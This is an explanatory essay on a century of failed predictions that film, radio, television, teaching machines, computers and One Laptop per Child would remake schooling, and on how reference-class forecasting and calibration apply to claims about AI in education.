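# What a century of failed predictions about teaching technology implies for forecasts of AI in education and work

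## What does it mean to calibrate a forecast against past predictions?

To calibrate a forecast against past predictions, a forecaster asks how often similar predictions came true and starts from that level of confidence before judging the details of the new claim. For more than a century, inventors, officials and scholars have predicted that a new technology would remake schooling, usually within about ten years. They made this prediction about film, radio, television, teaching machines, computers and online courses, and many now make it about artificial intelligence (AI).

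In February 2025 Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told Jimmy Fallon that a great doctor or a great teacher is still rare. With AI, "over the next decade, that will become free and commonplace", he said, as quoted in Tech.co's *Bill Gates*, and he gave great tutoring as an example. In 1913 Thomas Edison, who was then working on colour film and talking pictures, told a newspaper interviewer that books "will soon be obsolete in the public schools" and that "our school system will be completely changed inside of ten years" (*Edison Peers Into the Future of the Film*).

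Edison and Gates were both famous technologists making ten-year predictions about machines they knew well. Schools were still using books when Edison's decade ended, and *Ten Years from Now*, a notice in The Educational Screen, a magazine about teaching with film, later called his claim a "pompous absurdity". Edison's miss alone should hardly lower anyone's confidence in Gates's prediction, since a silent film reel and a system that answers questions have little in common. A long run of misses on many different machines would be harder to dismiss, though a forecaster would still have to decide whether the new machine belongs with the earlier ones.

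### A textbook that took eight years

The standard example of this way of reasoning comes from a school project. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls that in the 1970s he persuaded officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course in judgment and decision making. To write the curriculum and a textbook, he put together a team of experienced teachers, some of his psychology students, and Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development who was dean of the School of Education at the Hebrew University. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had written a detailed outline and a couple of chapters and had taught a few trial lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down, privately, how long it would take to hand the ministry a finished draft. The answers clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and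 a half.

He then asked Fox to recall other teams at the same stage of building a curriculum from scratch. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished and that, as far as he could recall, the rest had taken seven to ten years. He thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average compared with those teams. The team carried on and finished eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the textbook.

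Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later named the two ways of forecasting in this story. The *inside view* is a forecast built from the details of the case in hand. The team took this view when it extrapolated from the number of chapters it planned and the time the first two had taken. The *outside view* is a forecast built from how similar cases turned out. Those similar cases are the *reference class*, here the other teams that had started a curriculum from nothing. The *base rate* is how often something happened within that class, here a 40% rate of failure. Someone who knew only what kind of project this was would have given it a 60% chance of ever finishing, and almost no chance of finishing within two and a half years. Kahneman calls this estimate the baseline prediction, and he treats it as a starting point that the forecaster adjusts for the particulars of the case. Fox made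 such an adjustment when he judged the team below average, which made the forecast slightly worse.

Kahneman gives two reasons why the inside view failed. First, the early chapters were easy, and the members wrote them when their commitment was at its peak. Second, no plan allowed for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic trouble that later stopped work for long stretches. Each such event is unlikely, but there are many of them. If a project faces twenty independent mishaps, each with a 5% chance, its chance of escaping them all is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A planner who correctly judges each mishap unlikely, and so ignores it, will overlook the roughly 64% chance that at least one happens.

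Fox knew the history of the other teams, but his private estimate still fell inside the optimistic range. He had never connected that history with his own estimate until Kahneman asked his question. So a technologist who can recite Edison's prediction can still make a similar one.

Fox relied on his memory of a handful of teams, and Kahneman says that the close match between the outside view and the eventual eight years was a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method. His more modest general argument is that the outside view will show roughly where the answer lies if the forecaster chooses the reference class properly.

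Much of the disagreement about AI in schools is over which past technologies to compare it with. A forecaster could group AI with film and radio, which schools had to buy, install and fit into the timetable, or with the web and the smartphone, which pupils used whatever the school decided. Justin Reich, in *What past education technology failures can teach us*, calls AI an "arrival technology", meaning one that turns up in schools without anybody having chosen to adopt it. The OECD (2026) also distinguishes generative AI from earlier waves because so much of it is free to use and beyond the control of institutions. Even before anyone considers what the software can do, the comparison with film and radio suggests that AI will spread slowly, while the comparison with the web and the smartphone suggests that it will spread fast.

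### Probabilities, deadlines and conditions

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for any probability *p*, about a fraction *p* of the predictions given that probability come true. Suppose someone gives 80% to each of fifty predictions. If about forty come true, the stated probabilities can be trusted. If only ten do, this person's "80%" has meant 20% in practice, and it would be reasonable to treat their next "80%" as 20%.

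Gates and Edison said "will" and gave no percentages. Nobody can judge calibration from a single statement like that, but a listener can collect many of them and count how many came true. If confident announcements that a machine would remake schools within a decade have mostly failed, the share that came true is a starting probability for the next announcement, however sure the speaker sounds.

Calibrating against past predictions is only a start, because a forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Recognizing an exception requires knowledge of the particular case, which is why Kahneman recommends anchoring on the base rate and then adjusting.

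Counting how many predictions came true also requires a *resolution criterion* for each one, which is the date and the measurable condition that settle whether it did. Predictions about schools seldom have a good one. One example is the World Economic Forum's *Why robots could replace teachers as soon as 2027* (2017), whose deadline is now close. The article reports a much milder prediction than its title, by the education researcher Rose Luckin, that within a decade every teacher could have a dedicated AI assistant to take attendance, do routine grading and look for suitable lesson plans. The title will almost certainly turn out wrong, but Luckin's prediction is harder to score. A teacher with an internet connection can already get an AI system to draft a lesson, but it is unclear whether that counts as a "dedicated assistant", and a prediction about what teachers "could have" is very difficult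 to prove wrong.

The press treated Gates's remark in the same way. NBC DFW's *Bill Gates* has a headline about AI replacing many doctors and teachers within ten years. Gates's own words about tutoring concern its price and abundance. A free and competent tutor on every phone by 2035 would make those words true even if no teacher had lost a job. A criterion to settle the headline's stronger claim might be that, by the end of February 2035, at least half of American public-school pupils receive most of their mathematics teaching from software, according to a national survey. People can dispute the choice of threshold, but the survey would show whether it had been met.

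### Four levels of success and failure

A prediction about a teaching technology can come true at any of four levels, and much of the confusion clears up once forecasters have to say which one they mean.

*Access* is the share of schools or pupils who could use the technology. *Regular use* is the share who use it often enough to matter, and how long they keep using it. *Replacement* is how far the technology takes the place of teachers, books or classes. *Learning gain* is the measured improvement in pupils' knowledge or skills, compared with similar pupils who did not use the technology. Researchers usually state learning gains in standard deviations (SD), which measure the typical spread of pupils' scores. A gain of 0.2 SD would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

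People can use a tool only if they can get it, and it can help pupils learn or replace teachers only if people use it. Either of these effects can happen without the other.

The gap between access and regular use is easy to overlook because a product launch looks like success. Naim (2026) reports in the subtitle of *We built the AI study tool every parent wants* that almost nobody used it. He runs a tutoring marketplace and has a commercial reason to favor human tutors, but founders rarely admit publicly that their own product went unused. Korchevskyi (2026), in *Every child will get AI. Not every child will get a teacher*, notes a similar admission from Sal Khan, the online-education founder who had promised every student a personal AI tutor.

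Alpha School, a chain of American private schools where software teaches the academic subjects in two hours a day, has made claims at three of the levels. Its principal, Joe Liemandt, plans to reach a billion children in the next 20 years, according to the physician Peter Attia's podcast site. This claim about access is rare in having both a number and a date. Liemandt also told a podcast in 2025 that "every textbook, every lesson plan, every test, all of it is obsolete" (Chakarian, 2026, *No teachers, just AI*). This is Edison's claim about replacement, but in the present tense, so it has no deadline to check it against. The learning claim is that pupils learn twice as much as their peers in ordinary schools.

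The company has 46 schools so far, according to Krudy and Miller's *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?*. Much of the replacement has already happened in these schools, where the adults do no academic teaching and work as motivators and mentors, according to Alpha School's *The End of School as We Know It*. Alpha School bases its claim of a learning gain on standardised tests, but it concedes on the same page that the main challenge is to show that the model works outside a well-funded private school with a select student body. A learning gain, by definition, requires a comparison with *similar* pupils, and families who seek out and pay for an experimental school are unlikely to resemble the average. Mary Randolph's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* reported in August 2026 that researchers consider the science far from settled.

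A learning gain also has to last when pupils no longer have the tool. The OECD warns that pupils who hand tasks over to generative AI without pedagogical guidance produce better work but learn nothing extra. A forecaster who scores their homework will record a gain that may not appear in a later exam taken without the software.

Others who evaluate AI for schools use similar ladders. IDinsight's *Can AI strengthen foundational learning in African classrooms* recommends the AI Eval Playbook, which has four levels: whether the model performs as expected, whether users engage with it, whether teachers change their practice, and whether children learn more. The playbook starts one step earlier, with whether the software works at all, and has no separate level for replacement. Developers can do without that level when deciding whether to expand a pilot, but it is needed to score Edison's prediction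 that books would disappear.

Someone who predicted in 2007 that teenagers would soon carry smartphones would have been right, but a further prediction that the phones would make them better educated would have failed. In the Ryan Institute on Complexity's podcast interview *Why AI Might Not Change Education Much at All (with Justin Reich)* (2026), Reich points out that nearly every teenager in the connected world now has a pocket computer with access to most of the world's information and to any number of experts. He says the effects on education "range from not that much to maybe actually not that ...", and schools across the United States are banning the devices from class. Reich was speaking loosely and gave no measured effect, and phones were not handed out as teaching tools. The case is good evidence that access alone does not bring learning, but weaker evidence about software built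 to teach.

Gates himself now distinguishes what AI makes available from how much people learn. *Bill Gates’ Stark Warning on AI in Education* (Walsh, 2026) quotes an August 2026 essay in which he still expects AI to let people learn more than ever, but fears that it "could also lead to many people learning less". This is consistent with what he told Fallon, because free tutoring can become commonplace while learning declines.

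### Who argues from the record

Three writers often come up when people compare AI with past teaching technologies. Of these, Reich, who directs the Teaching Systems Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, bases the most explicit forecast on that history. He writes that he knows of no local or national school system that quickly adopted a digital technology and saw lasting benefits for its pupils, and he finds no sign that the first countries to connect their classrooms to the internet pulled ahead in educational attainment. (A comparison of whole countries could easily miss a modest gain.) He infers from this that teachers will first use AI to do what they already do, and that any benefits will be small, go disproportionately to the affluent, and depend on schools and families having time to work out new routines. He does not claim to know the outcome, and thinks that by 2035 AI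 may resemble either the web, which schools kept inviting in, or the mobile phone.

The historian Larry Cuban argued in *Teachers and Machines* (1986) that teachers take up the tools that fit their working conditions and make little use of the rest. In *Teaching Machines* (2021), Audrey Watters, a writer on education technology, traces promoters' promise of personalised learning by machine to decades before the personal computer. She infers that people who present the promise as new are leaving out what happened when it was made before. Cuban's argument applies mainly to predictions of regular use and replacement, and Reich's to predictions of learning gain. Neither gives much reason to doubt that AI will reach nearly every pupil, which is most of what Gates predicted in 2025.

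## What was predicted for film, radio, television and teaching machines, and what happened?

In 1913 Edison claimed that films would replace schoolbooks within ten years. He made a series of such claims in interviews between 1911 and 1925, and changed the deadline several times. Promoters of radio, television and teaching machines later made their own claims, most of which were vaguer than his. A few were much more modest than their reputation suggests.

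### Film

*Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025) traces Edison's statements to the magazines that first printed them. In July 1911 he told Moving Picture World that he could teach more accurate geography in half an hour of film than a teacher could in a month. That November he described to Harper's Weekly a studio as big as the Metropolitan Opera House and a film rental service at eight dollars a week, which he said wouldn't hire much of a teacher. By March 1912 he had a list of about 4,000 subjects to film. In November 1912 he told the Saturday Evening Post that he intended to do away with books in school, then corrected himself to say that he meant to try. He set his ten-year deadline in July 1913, in an interview with Frederick James Smith for The New York Dramatic Mirror. The film director D. W. Griffith made much the same prediction in 1915 and gave it "less than ten years".

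Edison gave many of the interviews to promote his Home Kinetoscope, a small projector with its own catalogue of films, according to *John Collier, Thomas Edison and the Educational Promotion of Moving Pictures* (Keeler, 2012). Keeler suspects that Edison's talk of abolishing textbooks was partly meant to provoke. In September 1913, within two months of the ten-year claim, a magazine called the Survey published a better forecast from people Edison had invited to his laboratory to see the films. Most of them liked the films and expected film to become a welcome addition to ordinary teaching. The philosopher John Dewey worried that children would watch activities when they ought to be doing them.

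The most famous version of the prediction is from 1922, when Edison said that film would in a few years "supplant largely, if not entirely, the use of text-books". Cuban opened a chapter of *Teachers and Machines* (1986) with the quotation, and most later writers copied it from him. He took it from a 1939 book by Harry Wise, who took it from Hugh Weir's interview with Edison in the November 1922 issue of McClure's. A shorter version had appeared in another magazine a month earlier. One later book dates part of the quotation to 1910 without giving a source. The date affects how the prediction is scored, because "a few years" from 1910 would have run out before Edison gave the interview. Historians also disagree about who said "It will revolutionize education!" Keeler attributes it to the woman interviewing Edison for the Saturday Evening Post, while *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions*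 attributes it to Edison.

In 1923 Edison seems to have allowed more time. *Moving Pictures to Replace Text Books* (1923), a newspaper headline from that August, shows that the prediction was still in circulation, and Time's *Education* column, probably at about the same date, reported it with a deadline of 20 years. On 21 February 1925 he was back to ten years, telling Weir, this time for Collier's, that textbooks "as the principal medium of teaching" would by then be as obsolete as the horse and carriage. This claim was slightly weaker than the one from 1913 because it left printed lessons a supplementary role. *Missed Opportunity*, a reprint in Lapham's Quarterly, dates the same words to 1921, but the Collier's date makes 1935 the safer deadline.

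In the Collier's interview, Edison also explained why his earlier prediction had failed. He had expected that once the novelty wore off, either the leading educators would take up the camera or it would develop as entertainment, and the second had happened. "When the educators failed to respond I lost interest", he said, and he thought his idea had perhaps been ahead of its time. He then predicted that educators would respond within another ten years. He mentioned no change in the schools since 1913, so the new forecast had no better basis than the old one.

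The second deadline had passed when a 1936 survey of 21,000 American school districts found about 6,000 silent-film projectors and 450 sound projectors, as Tyack and Hansot (1985) report in *Futures That Never Happened*. Fewer than a third of the districts could have had one, and the survey did not show how many of the machines worked. Film did last in schools as a supplement to courses teachers were already giving, and its successor, the video clip, is now an ordinary part of many lessons. Edison had also said in 1911 that moving pictures would "largely supplement the art of printing", and that more modest prediction was right.

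### Radio

Benjamin Darrow is often listed among the people whose predictions about school radio failed. In 1924 he ran the Little Red Schoolhouse, a series of broadcasts from Chicago funded by the retailer Sears, Roebuck. He later founded the Ohio School of the Air, a timetable of broadcast lessons for particular grades, with printed guides for teachers. Darrow and the companies behind him had an interest in school radio's success. His Ohio broadcasts, for example, used free airtime on a station owned by the radio manufacturer Powel Crosley.

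Darrow's claims were mild. In *Radio the Assistant Teacher* (1932), he said that the main aim was "to bring the world to the classroom", and as the title suggests, he expected the ordinary teacher to stay in charge. He wrote that American schools "may some day be using more than 300,000 radio sets", which no outcome could have disproved because he said only "may" and gave no date. Joy Elmer Morgan, an editor at the National Education Association, was bolder in the book's introduction, predicting that talking films, radio and television would be "as common as the book" tomorrow.

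Others did predict that radio would take over a definite share of teaching. *Education by Radio* (1932) described how this might work in New Hampshire, which had about 72,000 pupils. One teacher at a microphone would teach third-grade arithmetic to about 7,000 children. The broadcast would fill perhaps 40% of the period, leaving classroom teachers free to help individual children for the rest.

Schools never adopted radio on that scale. The 1936 survey found about 11,000 radios in its 21,000 districts, less than 4% of Darrow's figure. Schools of the air never reached more than about 10% of the country's schoolchildren, according to research from the early 1940s. The two big network series together reached about two million children at their peak, or 7%. The more popular one, NBC's Music Appreciation Hour, gave each age group half an hour every second week, or about 1% of class time, assuming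 a 25-hour school week. In 1943 a six-year study quoted by Cuban concluded that radio "remains a stepchild in education", even though it had spread quickly in homes.

Two years later William Levenson, who directed the Cleveland public schools' radio station, wrote that a portable receiver might one day be "as common in the classroom as the blackboard", though he gave no date. Receivers later became cheap enough for almost any school to buy, but daily use did not become common.

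Some local successes don't show up in the national figures. The Wisconsin School of the Air began in October 1931 and broadcast for more than forty years. It was meant for small rural schools, of which the state still had more than 4,000. One teacher there might cover every subject and grade without any training in music or art. Jim Schwalbach, one of the programme's teachers, taught drawing by radio for 34 years. The station put its audience at 25% of Wisconsin's pupils up to eighth grade in 1938–39, 54% in 1953–54 and 56% in 1959–60, but only 36% in 1970–71.

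These percentages are less reliable than they look. Teachers registered their classes separately for each series, and the station apparently estimated the number of pupils by assuming how many series an average pupil followed. In most of the years on record, the number of pupils is exactly the number of registrations divided by 3 or 2.5. Registered classes also may not have listened every week. But even half the reported audience would have been well above the national figure, and Portland, Oregon, ran its own school of the air from 1933 until the mid-1990s.

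Some people at the time judged radio's role correctly. John Elwood, a vice-president of NBC, said in *How Radio can aid the School-teacher* that broadcasting in its present form would "never supplant the individual instructor", though it could bring inspiration into the classroom. Elwood had a strong commercial reason to promote school radio, so a financial interest does not always lead to an exaggerated forecast.

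Some opponents of radio also overestimated it, because they accepted its promoters' forecast that it would replace teachers. The BBC began broadcasting to British schools in 1924. In 1929 the magazine Teachers World warned of a possible menace to education, and critics feared that teachers would become "machine minders". Tisdall (2026), in *Robot wars in the classroom*, finds that such fears have so far proved unfounded and that the teacher's authority in British classrooms has hardly weakened.

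### Television

The most important forecast for television came from a charity, the Ford Foundation, which gave American educational television more than $100 million from 1952 to the mid-1960s, Time reported. Its Fund for the Advancement of Education paid for early experiments in schools and colleges. Cuban writes that their main purpose was to relieve a severe teacher shortage as enrollments rose. An outstanding teacher would give a televised lesson to many schools at once, and the teacher in each classroom would lead related activities. The foundation did not sell televisions, although Tyack and Hansot mention that foundation officials often wanted a quick effect on schools. The plan had no single deadline, but it could relieve the shortage only if television took over a substantial share of class time.

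The best American test of televised teaching was in Washington County, Maryland, around Hagerstown. Broadcasts began there in 1956 and by 1960 reached every grade of every school, according to Suppes and Searle's *Survey of the Instructional Use of Radio, Television, and Computers*. In 1972 the average pupil received 117 hours of televised lessons, somewhat below the peak in 1968. Assuming a school year of 180 six-hour days, that was about 11% of class time, even though the district had full access, money and years of practice.

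In Hagerstown, pupils in the county's rural schools had been a quarter to a half of a grade behind those in town, but they caught up after three years of television. An evaluator thought that sharing the best teachers might explain this. That is plausible, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of television from the effects of other changes in those schools.

From 1961, the Midwest Program on Airborne Television Instruction, which also had Ford money, broadcast recorded lessons to schools in six states from an aircraft circling over Indiana. The aircraft could cover an area that would otherwise have needed many ground stations. Too few schools paid to join, and the flights ended in 1968.

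In American Samoa, Governor H. Rex Lee wanted to rebuild the territory's schools without waiting to train or bring in enough teachers. From 1964, television carried the core lessons, and within a few years most elementary pupils were watching for a quarter to a third of class time. Classroom teachers spent much of the remaining time preparing for the broadcasts and following them up. Television came closer to replacing teachers as the main source of instruction here than anywhere else. The project depended on a determined governor and a small, centrally run school system, and in the 1970s the territory cut television back to a supplement.

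The rest of the country had much less. Tyack and Hansot cite a 1961 study that found 1.65 television sets per school district, after a decade of enthusiasm in the education journals. Suppes and Searle report that by about 1970 American schools cost roughly $58 billion a year, of which school television received $12 million, or two cents in every hundred dollars. *Time* wrote that most of the country's 115 educational stations were barely surviving and that the Ford Foundation conceded that much of its money had been wasted, to a "depressing" degree. That judgement covered programs for adults as well as school lessons. But *Learning by Television* (Gross and Murphy, 1966), published by Ford's own Fund for the Advancement of Education, concluded that instructional television, though effective, had not lived up to its potential.

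They could call television effective because pupils usually learned about as much from a televised lesson as from an ordinary one. In the 421 comparisons that Suppes and Searle tabulate, television did better in 63, ordinary teaching did better in 50, and the other 308 showed no significant difference. These results would contradict a forecast that pupils would learn more from television. But Ford wanted to spread scarce teachers more widely, and for that it was enough that pupils learned equally well. Ford's forecast failed because schools used television so little.

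Television, like film, survived as enrichment that teachers could use or skip. *Sesame Street*, the best-known success in teaching by television, did not depend on schools. In its first-year evaluation, children who watched at home gained at least as much as children who watched in school under a teacher's supervision.

### Teaching machines

Teaching machines were meant to respond to the individual pupil, whereas film, radio and television send everyone the same lesson. In 1924 the psychologist Sidney Pressey, who already had a successful business in standardized tests, built a device that asked students multiple-choice questions and recorded their answers. By 1932 he was predicting an "industrial revolution" in education, but the Depression ended the project. In The MIT Press Reader's *Can the Classroom Ever Be Automated?*, Audrey Watters thinks people were right to spend what money they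 had on teachers instead.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner took up the idea in the 1950s. His machine broke a subject into a long series of small questions. Pupils worked at their own speed and answered each question before seeing the correct response. Teachers and publishers called this programmed instruction. Skinner recalled in the 1980s that he was soon promising "twice as much" learning with no more time or effort than ordinary lessons. He had a commercial reason to believe this, because he was looking for a manufacturer at the time.

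Skinner's promise included an amount but no date. On her site Hack Education, Watters describes a 1961 prediction in Popular Science that is easier to check, that half of all students would be using teaching machines by 1965. Nowhere near half ever did, and the machines largely failed as a business.

In 1960 a class of eighth-graders in Roanoke, Virginia, used teaching machines to work through a year of ninth-grade algebra in one term. This was weak support for Skinner, because it came from a single class doing something new, and the attention alone may have motivated the pupils. When the city extended the trial to several hundred pupils, those who worked through the same questions in a printed textbook did about as well as those who used machines. Any benefit came from the sequence of questions, which a school could buy much more cheaply as a book.

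Watters says that the first pupils to get teaching machines loved them but were sick of them after about three weeks. A decade later, *The Effectiveness of Alternative Instructional Media*, a 1973 survey of the research, listed first among the unanswered questions for future work whether programmed instruction could save time over longer periods and for more of the students. Programmed instruction nonetheless outlived the machines, in textbooks and in corporate and military training.

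The Stanford philosopher Patrick Suppes thought computers could do what mechanical devices could not. According to Pacific Standard's *The Intellectual Father of Personalized Education*, he set up a laboratory in 1963 with IBM's help, and elementary pupils took mathematics courses on its computers. In his 1966 article *The Uses of Computers in Education*, he predicted that "in a few more years" millions of schoolchildren would, like Alexander the Great as a prince, have a personal tutor "as well-informed and responsive as Aristotle".

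Ten years later, Suppes and Barbara Searle estimated that between 75,000 and 100,000 elementary pupils were using computers for drill and practice, a small fraction of the "millions" he had predicted. The drill did seem to help. In a Mississippi trial in 1967–68, pupils who had it gained more than their classmates in all six grades, and sixth-graders advanced by 1.7 grade levels, compared with 1.1 for their classmates. But a program that sets and marks exercises is far less capable than the Aristotle-like tutor Suppes had predicted.

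The New York Times obituary, Markoff's *Patrick Suppes, Pioneer in Computerized Learning, Dies at 92* (2014), called Suppes prescient on the grounds that students did get instant access to vast stores of knowledge through computer tutors. Today's chatbots match his description even more closely, and they reach far more than a few million children. He was badly wrong about the date but may have been roughly right about access. Recording his prediction only as "failed" would lose this distinction, which matters a great deal to anyone forecasting when such a tutor will arrive.

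### The predictions scored

The table scores each prediction at the four levels of access, regular use, replacement and learning gain. A dash means the prediction included no clear claim at that level.

| Prediction | Deadline | Access | Regular use | Replacement | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edison, 1913: film makes schoolbooks obsolete | 1923 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Not measured |
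| Edison, 1925: film becomes the main medium | 1935 | Missed; under a third of surveyed districts had a projector in 1936 | Missed | Missed | — |
| Darrow, 1932: 300,000 radios in schools | "Some day" | 11,000 in the 1936 survey | At most about 10% of pupils nationally; over half in Wisconsin by its own count | — | Mixed results |
| Levenson, 1945: radios as common as blackboards | None | Affordable later, never standard | — | — | — |
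| Ford Foundation, 1950s: television relieves the teacher shortage | None | 1.65 sets per district in 1961 | About 11% of class time in Hagerstown | Missed; came closest in Samoa | Usually equal to ordinary lessons |
| Popular Science, 1961: half of students use teaching machines | 1965 | Missed | Missed | — | — |
| Skinner, about 1960: pupils learn twice as much | None | — | — | — | Not established by 1973 |
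| Suppes, 1966: an Aristotle for millions of children | "A few more years" | Missed by 1976; arguably met about sixty years on | — | — | Gains from drill only |

Only three of the eight predictions in the table include a date, and none of the three came true by its date. Every prediction of replacement also failed, except for a few years in Samoa. The predictions about learning did better, because the lessons often worked about as well as a teacher's. The table is not a random sample, since historians tend to remember the predictions that make the best stories.

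### Cuban's cycle

Cuban saw these episodes as a cycle with four stages, which he called exhilaration, scientific credibility, disappointment and teacher-bashing. Promoters announce that a machine will transform teaching, and academic studies support their claims. Complaints then accumulate that teachers seldom use the machine, and critics blame the teachers. According to Cuban, the cycle is driven by people outside the classroom who are determined to change what happens inside it.

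He has since described the second stage differently. In his 1992 Education Week commentary, the machines reach only a few classrooms and teachers lose patience before the studies appear, and those studies find small effects. In Cuban and Jandrić's later conversation, the studies show limited or unimaginative use. A favorable study of a new tool is little evidence that the tool will last if every disappointment began with favorable studies, but it is more informative if early studies are usually discouraging.

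Radio fits the 1986 version best. In 1932 *Education by Radio* reported that Cleveland children who learned arithmetic with the help of broadcasts did better work than children who did not, and the "stepchild" verdict came eleven years later. But Darrow was already blaming teachers in 1932, while hopes were still high. He wrote that "the smug and the complacent teachers are most often the skeptical ones", and that they would eventually listen because they were followers. For film, Edison expressed both disappointment and blame in a single 1925 interview, when he complained that educators had failed to respond. Supporting science before that is harder to find. The endorsements of 1913 came from guests who had watched some films in a laboratory, and nobody had yet tested whether children learned from them.

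Enthusiasts could cite hundreds of research comparisons as proof that television worked, while skeptics could cite the same ones as proof that it added nothing. Tyack and Hansot agree with Cuban that reluctant teachers often became the scapegoats.

Teaching machines fit the first three stages, with Roanoke as the encouraging study, but barely fit the last. In Watters's account, they failed mainly because of the Depression, cautious manufacturers and, by the 1970s, public distrust of Skinner's idea of engineering behavior. Teachers played only a small part.

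The cycle describes how people talk about a technology better than it predicts how much schools will use it. Tyack and Hansot counted articles in an index of education journals over fifty years and found that interest in radio, film, television and programmed instruction tended to rise and fall in waves of four to eight years, each giving way to the next cure-all. Use could follow a different timetable. Wisconsin's school broadcasts reached their largest recorded share of pupils in 1959–60, 28 years after they began. By then, interest in the journals had long since shifted to television and was about to shift to teaching machines.

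## What was predicted for computers, laptops and online courses, and what happened?

In the 1960s, Patrick Suppes used computers to set exercises for children. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted children to program the computer instead, and he created the programming language Logo for this purpose. In 1984 he said, "I think the computer will blow up the school" (Cuban, *Teachers and Machines*, reprinted in The Daily Papert, 2011). By "the school" he meant classes grouped by age, a set curriculum, and teachers running exams. He thought none of these could coexist with the computer.

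Unlike Edison, Papert gave no deadline, and he said the change would come only where children had enough computers. A year earlier, according to Education Week (1983), he had described a school in which children would work toward academic goals largely on their own, with perhaps one lecture a week in each subject, and said he had no illusions about achieving it soon. But he was confident that projects already under way in New York City and at a Dallas school would start to convince educators that such changes were desirable.

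By 1998 he was less careful. Tes (1998) reported that he predicted radical changes over the next decade in a London lecture, because children with computers at home would put pressure on their schools. This prediction failed, since schools in 2008 still grouped children by age, followed a curriculum and set exams. The 1984 remark is harder to score, because it requires deciding when children had enough computers.

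### Computers that teachers seldom used

For much of the 1990s, Cuban measured how often teachers and pupils used the computers schools were buying. In *High-Tech Schools and Low-Tech Teaching* (1997), he reported that most American pupils spent less than an hour a week at a keyboard, or 2% to 3% of class time. By comparison, pupils in Hagerstown spent about 11% of class time on televised lessons in 1972. Supporters of computers blamed a shortage of machines, training and technical help. Cuban responded with figures from his own university, Stanford, where professors had plenty of all three.

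In a 1989 survey of more than 660 Stanford faculty members in the humanities and sciences, 94% used computers for research, class preparation and writing, but only 13% used them for demonstrations in class. In 1994, 59% of professors surveyed said they never used one in class. Most had not visited any of the five campus centers that offered help. Many said they had no time to develop software for their courses, so some practical obstacles remained, but Stanford had removed the ones that school reformers were proposing to spend money on.

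Schoolteachers showed a similar split between home and work. In a 1999 newspaper article, *Don't Blame Teachers for Low Computer Use in Classrooms*, Cuban wrote that about seven in ten had a computer at home. Fewer than two in ten used computers in class several times a week, three or four in ten did so about once a month, and the rest never did. Meanwhile, experts changed their advice on what to teach, from programming in BASIC in the early 1980s to word processing and spreadsheets, and then to web pages by the mid-1990s.

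Starting in 1998, Cuban and his graduate students spent two years visiting 11 schools and colleges in Silicon Valley. He chose the area because money and enthusiasm for computers were abundant there, so if computers were going to change teaching anywhere, they should have done so there. According to *This School Bytes!*, Gottlieb's article about the resulting book, *Oversold and Underused*, fewer than 5% of the teachers routinely taught with a computer and well over half never used one in class. Cuban found no clear evidence that computers had raised achievement. The sample is small, but low use in such a favorable place is strong evidence against the view that schools only needed more equipment.

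At least some teachers did later use technology regularly. In *Being Skeptical of Technology*, Cuban describes his 2018 book about more than forty Silicon Valley teachers who used technology in their daily lessons. The best of them had mastered it so well that it stayed in the background. Their example shows that the pattern he found around 2000 was not permanent, but he picked these teachers because they used technology, so they can't show how common such teaching had become.

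Papert could have replied that none of this tested his prediction, because California still had only about one computer for every six pupils in 2001. The next big project promised every child a computer.

### One Laptop per Child

In January 2005 Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, announced a $100 laptop for schoolchildren in poor countries. His project, One Laptop per Child, expected the children to use it to teach themselves and each other. The project originally estimated that it would ship 100 to 150 million laptops by the end of 2007, according to *One Laptop Per Child*, a 2009 analysis.

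Like Edison, Negroponte moved his deadline. Education Week (2006) reported in July that the project aimed for up to 150 million laptops by 2008. In a speech reported by Computerwoche, Negroponte said he hoped to ship 7 to 10 million in 2007 and 100 million in 2008. He also said that the World Bank had asked whether the project had done any studies, and that it had not, "but there is no time for pilots".

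The manufacturer did not begin production until December 2007. By the third quarter of 2008 it had made 370,500 laptops, less than half of 1% of the 100 million. According to the researcher Morgan Ames in CITRIS's *Morgan Ames on the Life, Death, and Legacy*, production eventually reached just under three million, and Peru and Uruguay received about a million each. That total was 2% to 3% of the original estimate, and reaching it took far longer than predicted.

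Several things went wrong. The laptop cost $199 instead of $100, not including training or repairs. The project at first required each government to order a million machines. Brazil, Libya and Nigeria each made early commitments on that scale, but these fell through. Intel marketed a competing laptop to some of the same governments, and Microsoft offered schools Windows and Office for $3 a copy. Negroponte had been confident that the plan would work "as long as we execute," but he had not accounted for what governments and competitors might do.

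His broader idea that small, cheap laptops would sell was much better. Computer makers copied it and sold 10 million small laptops, known as netbooks, in 2008, though mostly to people in cities and richer countries. Between 2006 and 2012, 20 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean gave public-school pupils nearly 10 million laptops of various kinds.

Peru's laptop program also had a large randomised trial, which film and radio never had. The government chose by lottery which rural primary schools would get laptops first, so the others served as a comparison group. Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, studied 318 schools after 15 months. The program had raised computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18 in participating schools but had no effect on academic performance or enrollment.

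Fifteen months may have been too short for teachers to learn a new way of working, so Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues followed 531 schools and their pupils for about ten years in *Laptops in the Long Run* (2025). They again found no significant effect on academic performance, on finishing primary or secondary school, or on going to university. In their summary for the Cato Institute, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), they say they can rule out an average gain of more than 0.05 SD in second-grade exams. A gain of 0.05 SD would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

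The evidence of harm is weaker. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reported that the laptops made pupils significantly less likely to finish primary and secondary school on time. In the later version, the researchers estimate that the laptops reduced on-time primary completion by 2.1 percentage points, but say the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. They still find that the program cut the share of primary pupils who moved up a grade each year by about one percentage point.

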